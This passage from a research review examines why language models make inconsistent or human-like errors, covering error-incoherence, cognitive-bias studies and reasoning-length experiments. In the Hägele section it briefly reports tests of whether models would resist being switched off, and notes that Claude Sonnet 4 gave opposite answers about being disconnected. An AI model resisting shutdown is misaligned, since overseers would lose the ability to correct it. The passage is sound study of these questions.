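The models that had to recall everything did so almost perfectly, but they strongly tended to start with the first word. The models that needed only the last few words did best near the end. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks, their accuracy dropped in the middle of the list, giving the same U-shaped curve that psychologists find in people. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but it now began at either end. Salvatore and colleagues got similar results when the models had to fill in gaps in sequences of random symbols, and Llama's curve was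 again much flatter.

The recency effect in this experiment came from the training task, which rewarded attention to the last words. The primacy effect is better evidence of a limit, because recalling the whole list did not favor its beginning. This effect seems to come from the design of the network. A transformer of this type reads in one direction, so every later token can draw on the first. The initial tokens often attract a large share of the attention weight whatever they contain, which researchers call an *attention sink*. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with strong attention sinks, the primacy effect disappeared, while recall of the last few words hardly changed. An older type of network that also reads in one direction showed a strong primacy effect, but T5, which reads its input in both directions, did not.

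### Random choices that accumulate

Each token a model samples becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. If it samples a wrong digit or makes a bad assumption, it usually continues as if that were correct. Two answers to the same question can therefore diverge at a single token and reach contradictory conclusions.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that it never corrects. It completes 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Errors that vary in size also accumulate. If each step adds an independent random error with variance s², the variance after n steps is ns². But if the model removes a tenth of its accumulated deviation before each new error, the variance levels off at about 5.3s², however long the answer.

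Ghosal and colleagues measured this growth. Whenever a model was about to stop, they blocked the marker that ends its thinking and inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue. In the test where accuracy had risen to 87.3% at 1,100 thinking tokens, it fell to 70.3% at an average of 15,980. They also sampled several answers after each "Wait" from the smallest model they tested, and the answers became more varied, slowly at first and then steeply.

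They explain the rise and the fall in accuracy with one simple model. The best answer is a point on a line, and the reward for an answer falls off around it in a bell curve with variance σᵣ². The model's answers are normally distributed around a point at distance d from the best one, with variance σ². The average reward is then

1/√(2π(σᵣ² + σ²)) × exp[−d²/(2(σᵣ² + σ²))].

The average reward is largest when σᵣ² + σ² = d², where d is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, σ² is the variance of its answers, and σᵣ is the width of the reward around the right answer. With d = 2 and σᵣ = 1, a model that always gives the same wrong answer has an average reward of 0.054. Spreading its answers to a variance of 3 raises the reward to 0.121, because some of them land near the right one. At a variance of 24, the reward falls to 0.074. The average answer is equally wrong in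 all three cases, which is why Ghosal and colleagues regard the gain from extra thinking as an illusion. Their models were small, though, and forcing a model to keep thinking may have different effects from letting it think unprompted.

In one experiment, dividing a fixed number of tokens among several independent attempts and taking the majority answer was up to about 20% more accurate than using them all on one long attempt. Random errors in separate attempts tend to cancel, while errors within a single attempt accumulate.

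### Error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues' research gives the most extensive measurements of how much of a model's error is random. In their split, if c is the correct answer and m is the model's average answer over many attempts, then

average of (answer − c)² = (m − c)² + average of (answer − m)².

The first term on the right is the squared statistical bias, and the second is the variance. Error-incoherence is the variance summed over all questions, divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors average to zero.

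The table shows four models that estimate the probability of a true statement, so the correct answer is 1. Each model except the first alternates between two answers.

| Answers | Squared statistical bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0% |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0.0400 | 0.1300 | 31% |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 31% |
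| 1.00 and 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 50% |

The second and third models have the same error-incoherence, although one has a hundred times as much error as the other. The fourth has the highest error-incoherence but is far more accurate than the first, whose error-incoherence is zero.

In most of their analysis, Hägele and colleagues use the cross-entropy version of this split, which replaces the ordinary average of the model's probabilities with a normalized geometric mean. They found similar patterns with squared error and right-or-wrong scoring.

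They gave each question to the same model at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice tests, they put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran each set three times, so the variance they measured includes the effects of both random sampling and changes to an irrelevant part of the prompt. The tests were GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (real programming problems, scored by automatic tests) and a set of questions about safety-relevant behavior, such as whether a model would resist being switched off. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 and are well behind today's best.

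### Longer reasoning and harder questions

Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, then calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every model and on every type of task, including programming, where they measured length in actions instead of tokens. Open-ended safety questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers measured only how much the meaning of a model's answers varied, and this also rose with length. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers from one attempt to the next.

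Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. One commenter on the forum LessWrong called it obvious, since models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes vary. But a hard question can also have one tempting wrong answer that a model gives every time, like the myths in TruthfulQA, and this would increase statistical bias.

To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. This shows that length is linked to error-incoherence beyond the difficulty of the question, but not that length causes it. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly end at more of the answer options than a short one can, which may be a feature of the questions themselves. Being undecided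 between two options may also make a model write more.

The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues sorted 5,700 MMLU questions into equal groups by how long a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the largest they tested, reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Statistical bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell quickly on easy questions and much more slowly on hard ones. As a result, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy.

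Results were similar on the hardest GPQA questions and for Google's Gemma 3 models. Llama 3 was the exception on MMLU. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

### More thinking and more attempts

Developers let users set a *reasoning budget*, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Hägele and colleagues varied this budget on GPQA, from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and from low to high for the OpenAI models. Higher budgets made the models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence in all but Claude Sonnet 4. That reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between shorter and longer attempts at the same question.

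A higher reasoning budget and spontaneously long reasoning had opposite effects on error-incoherence, although both mean more thinking tokens. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a higher budget helps a model notice and correct its mistakes, but they could not check this directly because the companies do not publish how their budgets work. They counted how often the word "Wait" appeared in the Qwen3 models' reasoning as a rough sign of self-correction. Its frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU more frequent use went with higher error-incoherence.

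Averaging several attempts had a much clearer effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32, and compared ten separate groups of each size. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts in a group, and the statistical bias did not change.

This is the expected result when attempts are independent. If the model in the table above that alternates between 0.90 and 0.50 instead chooses between them at random, a single attempt has a variance of 0.04 and an error-incoherence of 31%. Averaging 4 attempts reduces the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence to 10%, and averaging 32 reduces the error-incoherence to 1.4%. Further attempts barely reduce the total error, because the squared statistical bias of 0.09 remains.

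Averaging is also hard to use outside question answering. Hägele and colleagues note that a system that acts in the world usually cannot undo an action and try it 31 more times.

### Transformers that copy an optimizer

Claude, Qwen and the other models all learned from human text, so the variance in these results could come from the models' own limits or be copied from writers who disagree with one another. Hägele and colleagues' last experiment rules out copying because its training data contain no human text.

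They started with a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions, f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b), where b is the lowest point and the matrix A determines how steep the bowl is in each direction. They made it 50 times as steep in one direction as in another, which makes the bottom harder to reach efficiently. A short program, the *optimizer*, then took 4,096 steps from each of 20,000 random starting points, moving 0.005 in the steepest downhill direction each time. This gave about 80 million pairs of a position and the step the optimizer took from it.

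Hägele and colleagues wrote these numbers out as digits and trained transformers to predict the digits of the step from the digits of the position, just as a language model predicts text. The smallest model had about 47,000 parameters and the largest about 5 million. During training, each model always predicted from a position that the optimizer had actually reached. In the test, it predicted a step, took it, predicted the next step from its new position, and so on for 2,048 steps. A small error in one step therefore affected every position after it.

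The optimizer always took the same step from a given position, and every path led to the same lowest point. The models therefore had no conflicting examples to copy, so any inconsistency beyond the optimizer's own step length had to come from the models themselves.

Hägele and colleagues started each model from 4,096 points and compared its end points with the lowest point of the bowl. The distance from the average end point to the lowest point is the statistical bias, and the scatter of the end points is the variance. They weighted distances by the steepness of the bowl. In models of every size, error-incoherence rose with each step. Small models eventually could no longer follow the right path and stopped making progress, which kept their variance down.

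Larger models followed the optimizer's path for longer and finished closer to the lowest point. Variance fell with size, but statistical bias fell much faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error (higher error-incoherence). The larger models were still more consistent in absolute terms. In their blog post on the research, Hägele and colleagues make the same point about scaling in general, writing that both parts of the error shrink as models grow.

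The models in the test always took the most probable digit, so random sampling did not contribute to the variance. A model that started twice from the same point would follow the same path, so averaging repeated runs would not help. The variance is between different starting points. It comes from small errors in the model's copy of the optimizer, which differ from place to place and carry forward from step to step.

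The experiment's design may explain part of the rise in the variance share. Because the optimizer's steps are all the same length, it cannot settle at the lowest point and instead crosses back and forth once it is less than one step away. A perfect copy would do the same, ending very close to the lowest point but on various sides of it, so its error would be tiny and almost all variance. As models become better copies, their error-incoherence should therefore approach 100% even if they never go off course.

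### What the measure leaves out

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic objected that the share of a model's error that comes from variance is not what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of over 99.9%, but it would almost never make a mistake and could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A broken model that always gave the same answer would score as perfectly coherent on this measure.

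Others on the forum added that variation is sometimes the best policy. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, and a writer who asks a model for ideas wants different ones each time.

The critic also disputed the claim that larger models are often more incoherent. In his reading, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. He thought the optimizer experiment had little bearing on the dangers of advanced AI. The small transformers missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to reach it, and he thought this was no evidence about a capable system with a different goal.

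His objection to the measure is correct for the ordinary meaning of "incoherence". It also applies to coherence in the sense of probabilities and preferences that fit together, which error-incoherence does not test. His objection to the size trends is a matter of emphasis, because Hägele and colleagues report that the effect of size varies between experiments. Another commenter thought he was too quick to dismiss the optimizer result, which is at least weak evidence about whether models learn the right target before they learn to pursue it reliably.

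One of the researchers agreed in a reply with some of the criticism, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what they had measured, and accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for AI safety. Hägele and colleagues then revised the blog post and the paper to use the term "error-incoherence". The blog post originally called the results "evidence" that AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of wrong goals, and now calls them "a piece of evidence". In a later reply, a member of the team defended the measure, saying it was meant to show what a model's failures look like, and that how often they occur is a separate question.

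Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate why error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning and sometimes with model size, but they offer two possible reasons. The first is that a model is a system that moves from state to state, and very few such systems behave as though they were pursuing a fixed goal. The critic replies that very few such systems write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. The second reason is that random errors accumulate over a sequence of steps unless something corrects them. The experiments with averaging and with the optimizer are consistent with this, but they do not show that it happens when a language model reasons about a hard question.

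## Why a human-looking error does not reveal its cause

Language models make many of the mistakes that psychologists have found in people. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight well-known cognitive biases and collected more than 2.8 million answers. The models showed the expected bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

Language models learn from human text, so they may have copied their human-like errors from it. Such an error is stronger evidence of copying if it would rarely appear without copying. Suppose that, before we see the error, copying and the model's own limits are equally likely causes. If copying would produce the error 90% of the time and limits only 10% of the time, seeing it raises the probability of copying to 0.9. If limits would produce it 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

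Like language models, people have limited time and computation, so a model's own limits may well produce human-like errors. Two studies found human-like patterns in language models, but one attributed them to the training data and the other to how the models compute.

### What survives a retelling

In a *transmission chain* experiment, one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on, as in the game of telephone. Psychologists record which details survive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, repeated five such experiments with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to shorten a story, then to shorten its own summary, for three rounds, and ran each chain five times.

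| Details that ChatGPT kept more often | Compared with | Estimated difference in share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a gender stereotype | Not fitting it | 6 points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32 points |
| Threats, in a report on a product | Other statements | 52 points |
| Negative, social or biologically strange events, in invented myths | Other content | 8 points |

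When ChatGPT summarized a story about a girl flying to Australia, it tended to keep the detail that she sat near a man with a nasty cold and drop her later move to business class. The girl also saw a man take an old woman's bag, which could have been help or theft, and the summaries mostly presented it as something bad. People have the same preferences for negative details and interpretations.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield think people evolved these preferences because missing a threat usually does more harm than missing a benefit. ChatGPT did not evolve, but its training text probably contains a lot of such content, because people have long passed it on more readily than other content. Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that a bias in a language model "can only be a product of its training material".

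The word "only" is too strong, because the researchers did not examine or change the training material. The task itself could explain some of the results. Their product experiment asked for help for a friend who wanted to buy running shoes. A useful summary would mention that the strap can cause sprained ankles before mentioning that the fabric may smell. In a story, a student's affair with a professor matters more than the weather. A program that had learned only to write useful summaries might keep the same details. The preference for gender stereotypes is harder to explain this way. The training text is a more natural explanation for that preference, but the effect was also the smallest.

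ChatGPT's preferences also differed from people's. In the original stereotype experiment, people at first kept more of the details that did not fit the stereotype, and they came to prefer the stereotypical details only later in the chain. ChatGPT preferred the stereotypical details from its first summary. It also kept gossip better than other social information, while people had kept both equally well. Acerbi and Stubbersfield take these differences as signs that the preferences arise through different mechanisms in people and in the model. The differences could fit copying, since much published text has already been retold many times, but they could also fit other explanations.

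By contrast, Scholten and colleagues (2024) argue in *Metacognitive Myopia in LLMs* that researchers have mostly blamed training data and the people who label it, and so have missed causes in the models' computation.

### Violations that follow a formula

Zhu and Griffiths looked for such a cause in probability judgments. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as rainy and cold, and twelve were about politics and society, such as Britain having left the EU and Greece having left it. Each model gave separate probabilities for A, for B and for combinations such as "A and B" and "B and not A". It had to reply with only a number, so it could not work through the problem first.

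Zhu and Griffiths then added and subtracted these answers in eight *identities*, sums that equal zero if the probabilities are coherent. The identities differ in how many more terms they add than subtract.

| Example of an identity | Terms added | Terms subtracted | Typical result in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 2 | About zero |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 2 | 1 | Above zero |
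| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 3 | 1 | About twice as far above zero |

All four models showed this pattern. It would be strange for them to have copied it directly, because people seldom write down probabilities for every part of such a sum. But a model could learn a simpler habit from people, such as keeping its estimates close to one half, that would produce the same pattern.

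The Bayesian Sampler, the model of human judgment described earlier, shows why a human-looking error does not reveal its cause. Its average judgment is (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β), where N is the number of cases a person recalls and 2β is the weight of the prior. The β/(N + 2β) part is the same for every event, so it cancels in an identity that adds as many terms as it subtracts, and the identity comes to zero on average. With one extra added term, the average violation is β/(N + 2β), and with two it is twice that.

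The next table applies the formula to the second identity, with β = 1.

| | Underlying probability | Average judgment, N = 2 | Average judgment, N = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| B and not A | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| A or B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Violation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

A judge who recalls nothing (N = 0) answers 0.5 to every question, so the violation is 0.5. As N grows, the violation shrinks towards zero. If a model copied the violation from people, reproducing their average judgments more and more exactly as it grew, its violation would instead settle at the human level.

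### What the size of the violations shows

The larger model in each family had smaller violations on average than the smaller one, although none of the four was perfectly coherent. The sampling account predicts this difference if a larger model behaves like a judge with a larger N.

Copying could also make violations shrink as models improve, over part of the range. A weak model that hardly understands the questions may answer close to 0.5 every time, which produces larger violations than people's. As it gets better at predicting human judgments, its violations would fall to the human level. They would have to fall well below that level to rule out copying as the explanation. In the election study by Imannezhad and colleagues, GPT-5 made far fewer errors than people on combinations of events. But by then OpenAI was training its models on much more than the prediction of human text, so this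 result does not isolate the effect of computation.

A competing account of human judgment fits the averages equally well. In Costello and Watts's *probability theory plus noise* model (2014), a person recalls cases but misreads each one with probability d, mistaking a rainy day for a dry one or the reverse. The average judgment is (1 − 2d)θ + d. With d = 0.25, this exactly matches the judgments in the N = 2 column above and gives the same violation of 0.25.

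The two accounts differ on what more computation would do. In the Bayesian Sampler, recalling more cases removes the violation. In Costello and Watts's model, only more accurate reading would reduce it. A person who misreads a quarter of cases violates the identity by 0.25 on average, even after recalling a million of them.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) acknowledge in *The Bayesian Sampler* that the two models predict the same averages for single events and for combinations with "and" and "or". Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities and for how repeated answers vary. In two experiments with people, the Bayesian Sampler predicted average judgments better, but which model best fitted the variation between a person's answers depended on how many cases the researchers assumed people recall.

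Zhu and Griffiths also asked each language model the same questions five times. As with people, the answers varied most for events with probabilities near one half and least for those near 0 or 1. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this pattern too, because the variance of its judgments is Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)². With β = 1, raising N from 2 to 18 lowers the largest variance from 0.031 to 0.011 and widens the range of average judgments from 0.25–0.75 to 0.05–0.95. Larger language models showed both changes.

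But Zhu and Griffiths found that lower temperatures tended to shift the results in the same direction. Temperature affects only how a model samples from the probabilities it has already computed, so a shift that looks like a larger N can occur without more computation.

For a language model, the prompt takes the place of the remembered cases, and N measures how strongly the question moves the answer away from a default rather than counting anything inside the model. Zhu and Griffiths use a theorem of de Finetti's to treat next-word prediction as if the model computed how plausible each value of θ is given the prompt and then output the most plausible one. They assume that the order of the observations does not matter, but concede that this may not hold for individual tokens. Their argument also does not explain where a model's default comes from. Models learn their defaults in training, so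 the pull towards one half could come from text written by people who hedge.

Zhu and Griffiths call the connection a conjecture and say that their data do not distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from Costello and Watts's model. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because it seems a better match for how neural networks work.

### Human-like errors without human answers

A system can make human-like errors even if it has never seen a human answer. The clearest example comes from research showing that people make two opposite errors when they combine a starting probability with new evidence.

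In *base-rate neglect*, people give the starting probability too little weight. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. The probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0891), or about 9%. A person who ignores how rare the disease is will estimate a far higher probability.

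In *conservatism*, people give the evidence too little weight. Suppose one bag contains 70% red balls and 30% blue, and another contains the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws eight red balls and four blue ones, putting each ball back after drawing it. The odds that it is the mostly red bag are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. A conservative judge gives a figure much closer to 50%.

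Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, explain both errors with one mechanism. They propose that the brain learns a shortcut straight from question to answer. Because the shortcut has limited capacity, it becomes most accurate on the kinds of question that come up most often. They implemented the idea as a small neural network and trained it on simulated problems to get as close as possible to the exact answers. The training used no human judgments, yet the network made both of the human errors, depending on the problems it had practiced on.

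When a problem gives a starting probability and new evidence, the correct answer on a logarithmic scale of odds is x + y, where x stands for the starting probability and y for the strength of the evidence. Suppose, as a simplification, that a system can use only one of the two. If x and y are independent and average zero in the training problems, ignoring either one adds an average squared error equal to its variance, so the system does best to ignore whichever varies less. If x has a variance of 4 and y a variance of 1, it ignores the evidence, which is extreme conservatism. If the variances are reversed, it ignores the starting probability, which is base-rate neglect.

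Dasgupta and colleagues confirmed the prediction in a new experiment. They controlled which of the two errors appeared by changing the mix of problems. They also applied the theory to *belief bias*, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

A language model could acquire base-rate neglect in the same way, from text in which starting probabilities seldom matter, even if every worked solution in that text were correct. The error would still come from the model's limits, because a system with enough capacity could learn the exact rule. Removing human mistakes from the training text would not prevent it, but changing the mix of problems might. Under the erotetic theory that the Oxford researchers tested, a model could likewise learn fallacies from valid reasoning.

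### Common answers and rare ones

A language model learns how often strings of text occur, and this affects its answers even to questions where frequency is irrelevant. The resulting errors come from neither human error nor, at least directly, a shortage of computation.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this with five models on 11 tasks in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024). One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When the task was to reverse a list of words, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

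Task frequency also mattered. GPT-4 was better at the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, than at a rare version (42% against 23%). In one example, it decoded a cipher with a shift of 13 but failed with a shift of 12. The shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text. GPT-4 could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed on a similar formula with no special use.

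Suppose a model is decoding a cipher, and its decoding favors the correct but rare sentence over a common one by 10 to 1, while the common sentence is 50 times as frequent in text. If the model combines the two, the odds are 5 to 1 for the common sentence, and at temperature 1 it gives this wrong answer 83% of the time. If someone then asked it in another conversation to encode that answer, it would contradict itself, because the result would not match the original message.

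A model can decode a message wrongly even if nobody has written a wrongly decoded message, though the error could look human. GPT-4 counted correctly in an example where the answer was 30 but failed in one where it was 29. An observer might compare this to people's liking for round numbers. McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure to "30" appearing in text much more often than "29". People's liking for round numbers may be one reason for that difference in frequency, but the model could make the error without anyone having miscounted.

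McCoy and colleagues argue that researchers should study language models as systems shaped by the task of predicting text, and that tests designed for people will miss weaknesses people do not share. They compare these weaknesses to human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a body that evolved for four legs.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), they tested whether training a model to reason removes the effect by giving some of the same tasks to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks, but the effect remained. On the cipher, it decoded 92% of messages with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely, a gap no smaller than GPT-4's.

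At first, o1-preview seemed equally good at common and rare tasks, but many of its scores were close to 100%, which could have hidden a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for example by having the model sort words that all began with "i", it did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at normal order. It also used more thinking tokens on unlikely answers. It scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, but used far more tokens on the second task.

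This suggests that thinking can compensate for the influence of frequency, though it takes more computation. The test does not show how much of o1-preview's improvement came from thinking and how much from its additional training. McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the effect could survive a long chain of reasoning. The model may favor common text as it writes out its reasoning, and it may choose the line of reasoning that leads to a more familiar answer. They suggest letting models run computer code, whose output does not depend on how common an answer is. The test dates from September 2024, and today's reasoning models are far more capable.

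### Errors that may be reasonable

Some apparent errors may not be errors. The philosopher David Thorstad defends this view for several of the cognitive biases that researchers have reported in language models. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Thorstad, 2024) uses an approach from a long-running debate about people, in which some researchers argue that psychologists have applied the wrong standards. He develops the argument with three cases in a longer manuscript, *Cognitive bias in large language models*.

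In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an ace on one side, it has a two on the other". The logical answer is the ace and the seven, since only an ace paired with something other than a two would break the rule. Fewer than one person in ten gets this right, and many turn over the two. In tests by Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), DeepMind's model Chinchilla gave the logical answer at most about half the time and also tended to choose the two.

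Thorstad's defense relies on work by Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater. They assume that people read the rule as a claim about which values usually appear together, and that aces and twos are rare. Most cards without a two will then also lack an ace, so turning over the seven would probably reveal nothing of interest, while turning over the two is more informative. Thorstad argues that if this is a reasonable way for people to read the puzzle, it is at least as reasonable for a model. Chinchilla also moved substantially towards the logical answer after a little practice, so it was capable of the logical reading.

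In the second case, Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng (2023) trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug combinations into five categories. In 85.2% of the descriptions, the drugs did not interact. The researchers then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and expected an unbiased model to choose each category 20% of the time. After training on the full set, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" about 72% of the time. They called this an availability bias, meaning that the model relied too heavily on readily available information. Thorstad replies that a sensible judge with no other information would use the base rate, and that GPT-3, if anything, relied on it too little. His reply works less well for a version trained on only 100 examples, which chose "no interaction" about 98% of the time, more often than the base rate justifies.

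In the third case, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt (2022) put misleading code in front of a programming problem, and two code-writing models made more mistakes and often reused the misleading lines. Thorstad points out that the code was very similar to a correct solution, and that programmers rarely include code meant to mislead. A model that treats the code in its prompt as relevant will usually be right.

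He also argues that when very different systems show the same apparent bias, the bias is evidence of a sensible response to the problem, because the systems would be unlikely to make the same mistake independently. This argument is weak for language models, which learned from human text and so are not independent of people. It would be stronger for a network like the one Dasgupta and colleagues trained on simulated problems, although that network shows that systems with similar limits can make the same mistake.

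Thorstad accepts that a 2023 study by Alaina Talboy and Elizabeth Fuller, which used the disease problem, found good evidence of framing effects in language models. He considers these effects undesirable.

Even a violation of the laws of probability can be justified, because accuracy and coherence can conflict. Zhu and colleagues based the Bayesian Sampler on this idea. A person who recalls only two cases and reports the raw frequency can answer only 0, 0.5 or 1. These answers are coherent on average, but for an event with a probability of 0.3 their average squared error is 0.105. Adding the prior with β = 1 reduces the error to 0.036 but introduces the violation of 0.25. On this view, the incoherence is a side effect of improving estimates from a small sample. For an event with a probability of 0.02, however, the prior increases the error from 0.010 to 0.060, so it helps only a judge who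 seldom has to estimate very rare or nearly certain events.

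## Experiments that change how much computation the model has

An error's appearance does not reveal its cause, so researchers can change one possible cause and see whether the error changes too. If a model gets more computation while its training data stay the same, incoherence caused by a lack of computation should shrink. Incoherence copied from human text should stay, or come closer to the human pattern, because extra computation helps the model predict what people write.

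Both predictions have exceptions. A model given more time to think may work out that two wordings describe the same choice and drop an inconsistency it copied from human text. It may also spend the extra time on something unrelated to its error and keep an inconsistency that came from its own limits.

An experimenter can add computation by letting a model think longer, asking it repeatedly and averaging the answers, or using a larger model.

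### More thinking time

Many psychologists blame people's cognitive biases on fast, intuitive judgment and think slower deliberation can correct them. If thinking tokens work like deliberation, a model that uses more of them should show weaker biases. Obada Kraishan tested this prediction in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* with 30 short scenarios about management decisions, five for each of six biases.

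Each scenario had two versions with the same relevant facts. The altered version also contained something that should not matter, such as an arbitrary number. The models answered by choosing from 7 or 11 numbered options, ten times per version at temperature 1. In all, Kraishan made 12,350 calls to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The score for a scenario is

s = k(μ_T − μ_C)/(n − 1),

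where μ_C and μ_T are the average option numbers for the control and altered versions, and n is the number of options. The factor k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. If a model chooses option 4 on average in the control version and option 6 in the altered one, on an 11-option scale, the score is 2/10 = 0.2. The size of the score without its sign measures how much the irrelevant feature moved the answer in either direction.

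In each of the four model families, Kraishan compared a model that thinks with one that does not. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the non-thinking model was the same model with thinking switched off. Thinking cannot be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the thinking version of Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with separate models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct.

The irrelevant features moved the thinking model's answers slightly more than the non-thinking model's in every family. The average difference was +0.031 (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074, p = 0.157), which could be due to chance. Typical shifts were between 0.24 and 0.30, so thinking probably removed at most a small part of them.

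Kraishan then looked for a trend as thinking increased, but the ceilings had little effect on how much the models thought. The table gives the average number of thinking tokens per answer at each ceiling.

| Ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
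| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The service that passed on the requests converted GPT-5.1's ceilings into a single effort level, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded theirs. Kraishan therefore compared the scores with the number of tokens each model actually used. No model's shifts became reliably smaller as it thought more. The amount Claude thought changed most with the ceiling, and its shifts stayed about the same size from no thinking to several hundred tokens. GPT-5.1's shifts grew slightly, but it used either no thinking tokens or about 117, so this trend only reflects the difference between thinking off and thinking on.

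The direction of the shifts was less expected.

| Cognitive bias | Usual effect on people | Average score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls estimates towards itself | +0.163 | 0.037 |
| Framing | Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss changes the choice | −0.336 | 0.010 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | 0.256 |
| Confirmation bias | People favor information that fits what they already believe | −0.139 | 0.227 |
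| Escalation of commitment | Past investment makes people stay with a failing plan | −0.070 | 0.197 |
| Availability | Events that come to mind easily seem more likely | −0.035 | 0.256 |

Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment went in the opposite direction in all seven models. After the p-values are corrected for testing six biases, only the reversal of framing is statistically significant.

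Neither explanation fits the framing results well. If the models had copied the framing effect from people, they would have shifted in the human direction, as in the disease problem, but the wording moved them the opposite way by a third of the scale. More thinking should have reduced the shifts if too little thinking caused them, yet Claude's and GPT-5.1's average scores moved slightly further from the human direction. Anchoring is the effect that best fits copying, because it ran in the human direction and persisted with extra thinking.

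Kraishan suggests that developers may have overcorrected: training that rewards rational-looking answers could push a model past neutrality, so that it corrects for a framing effect that isn't influencing it. The error would then come from fine-tuning, not from people's inconsistency or the model's size. Kraishan presents this only as an interpretation that fits the data. The reversed score for loss aversion has another possible explanation, because someone who maximized expected value would also get a reversed score on these scenarios. That person's choices would be coherent, so the loss aversion score, the largest in the table, may not show incoherence.

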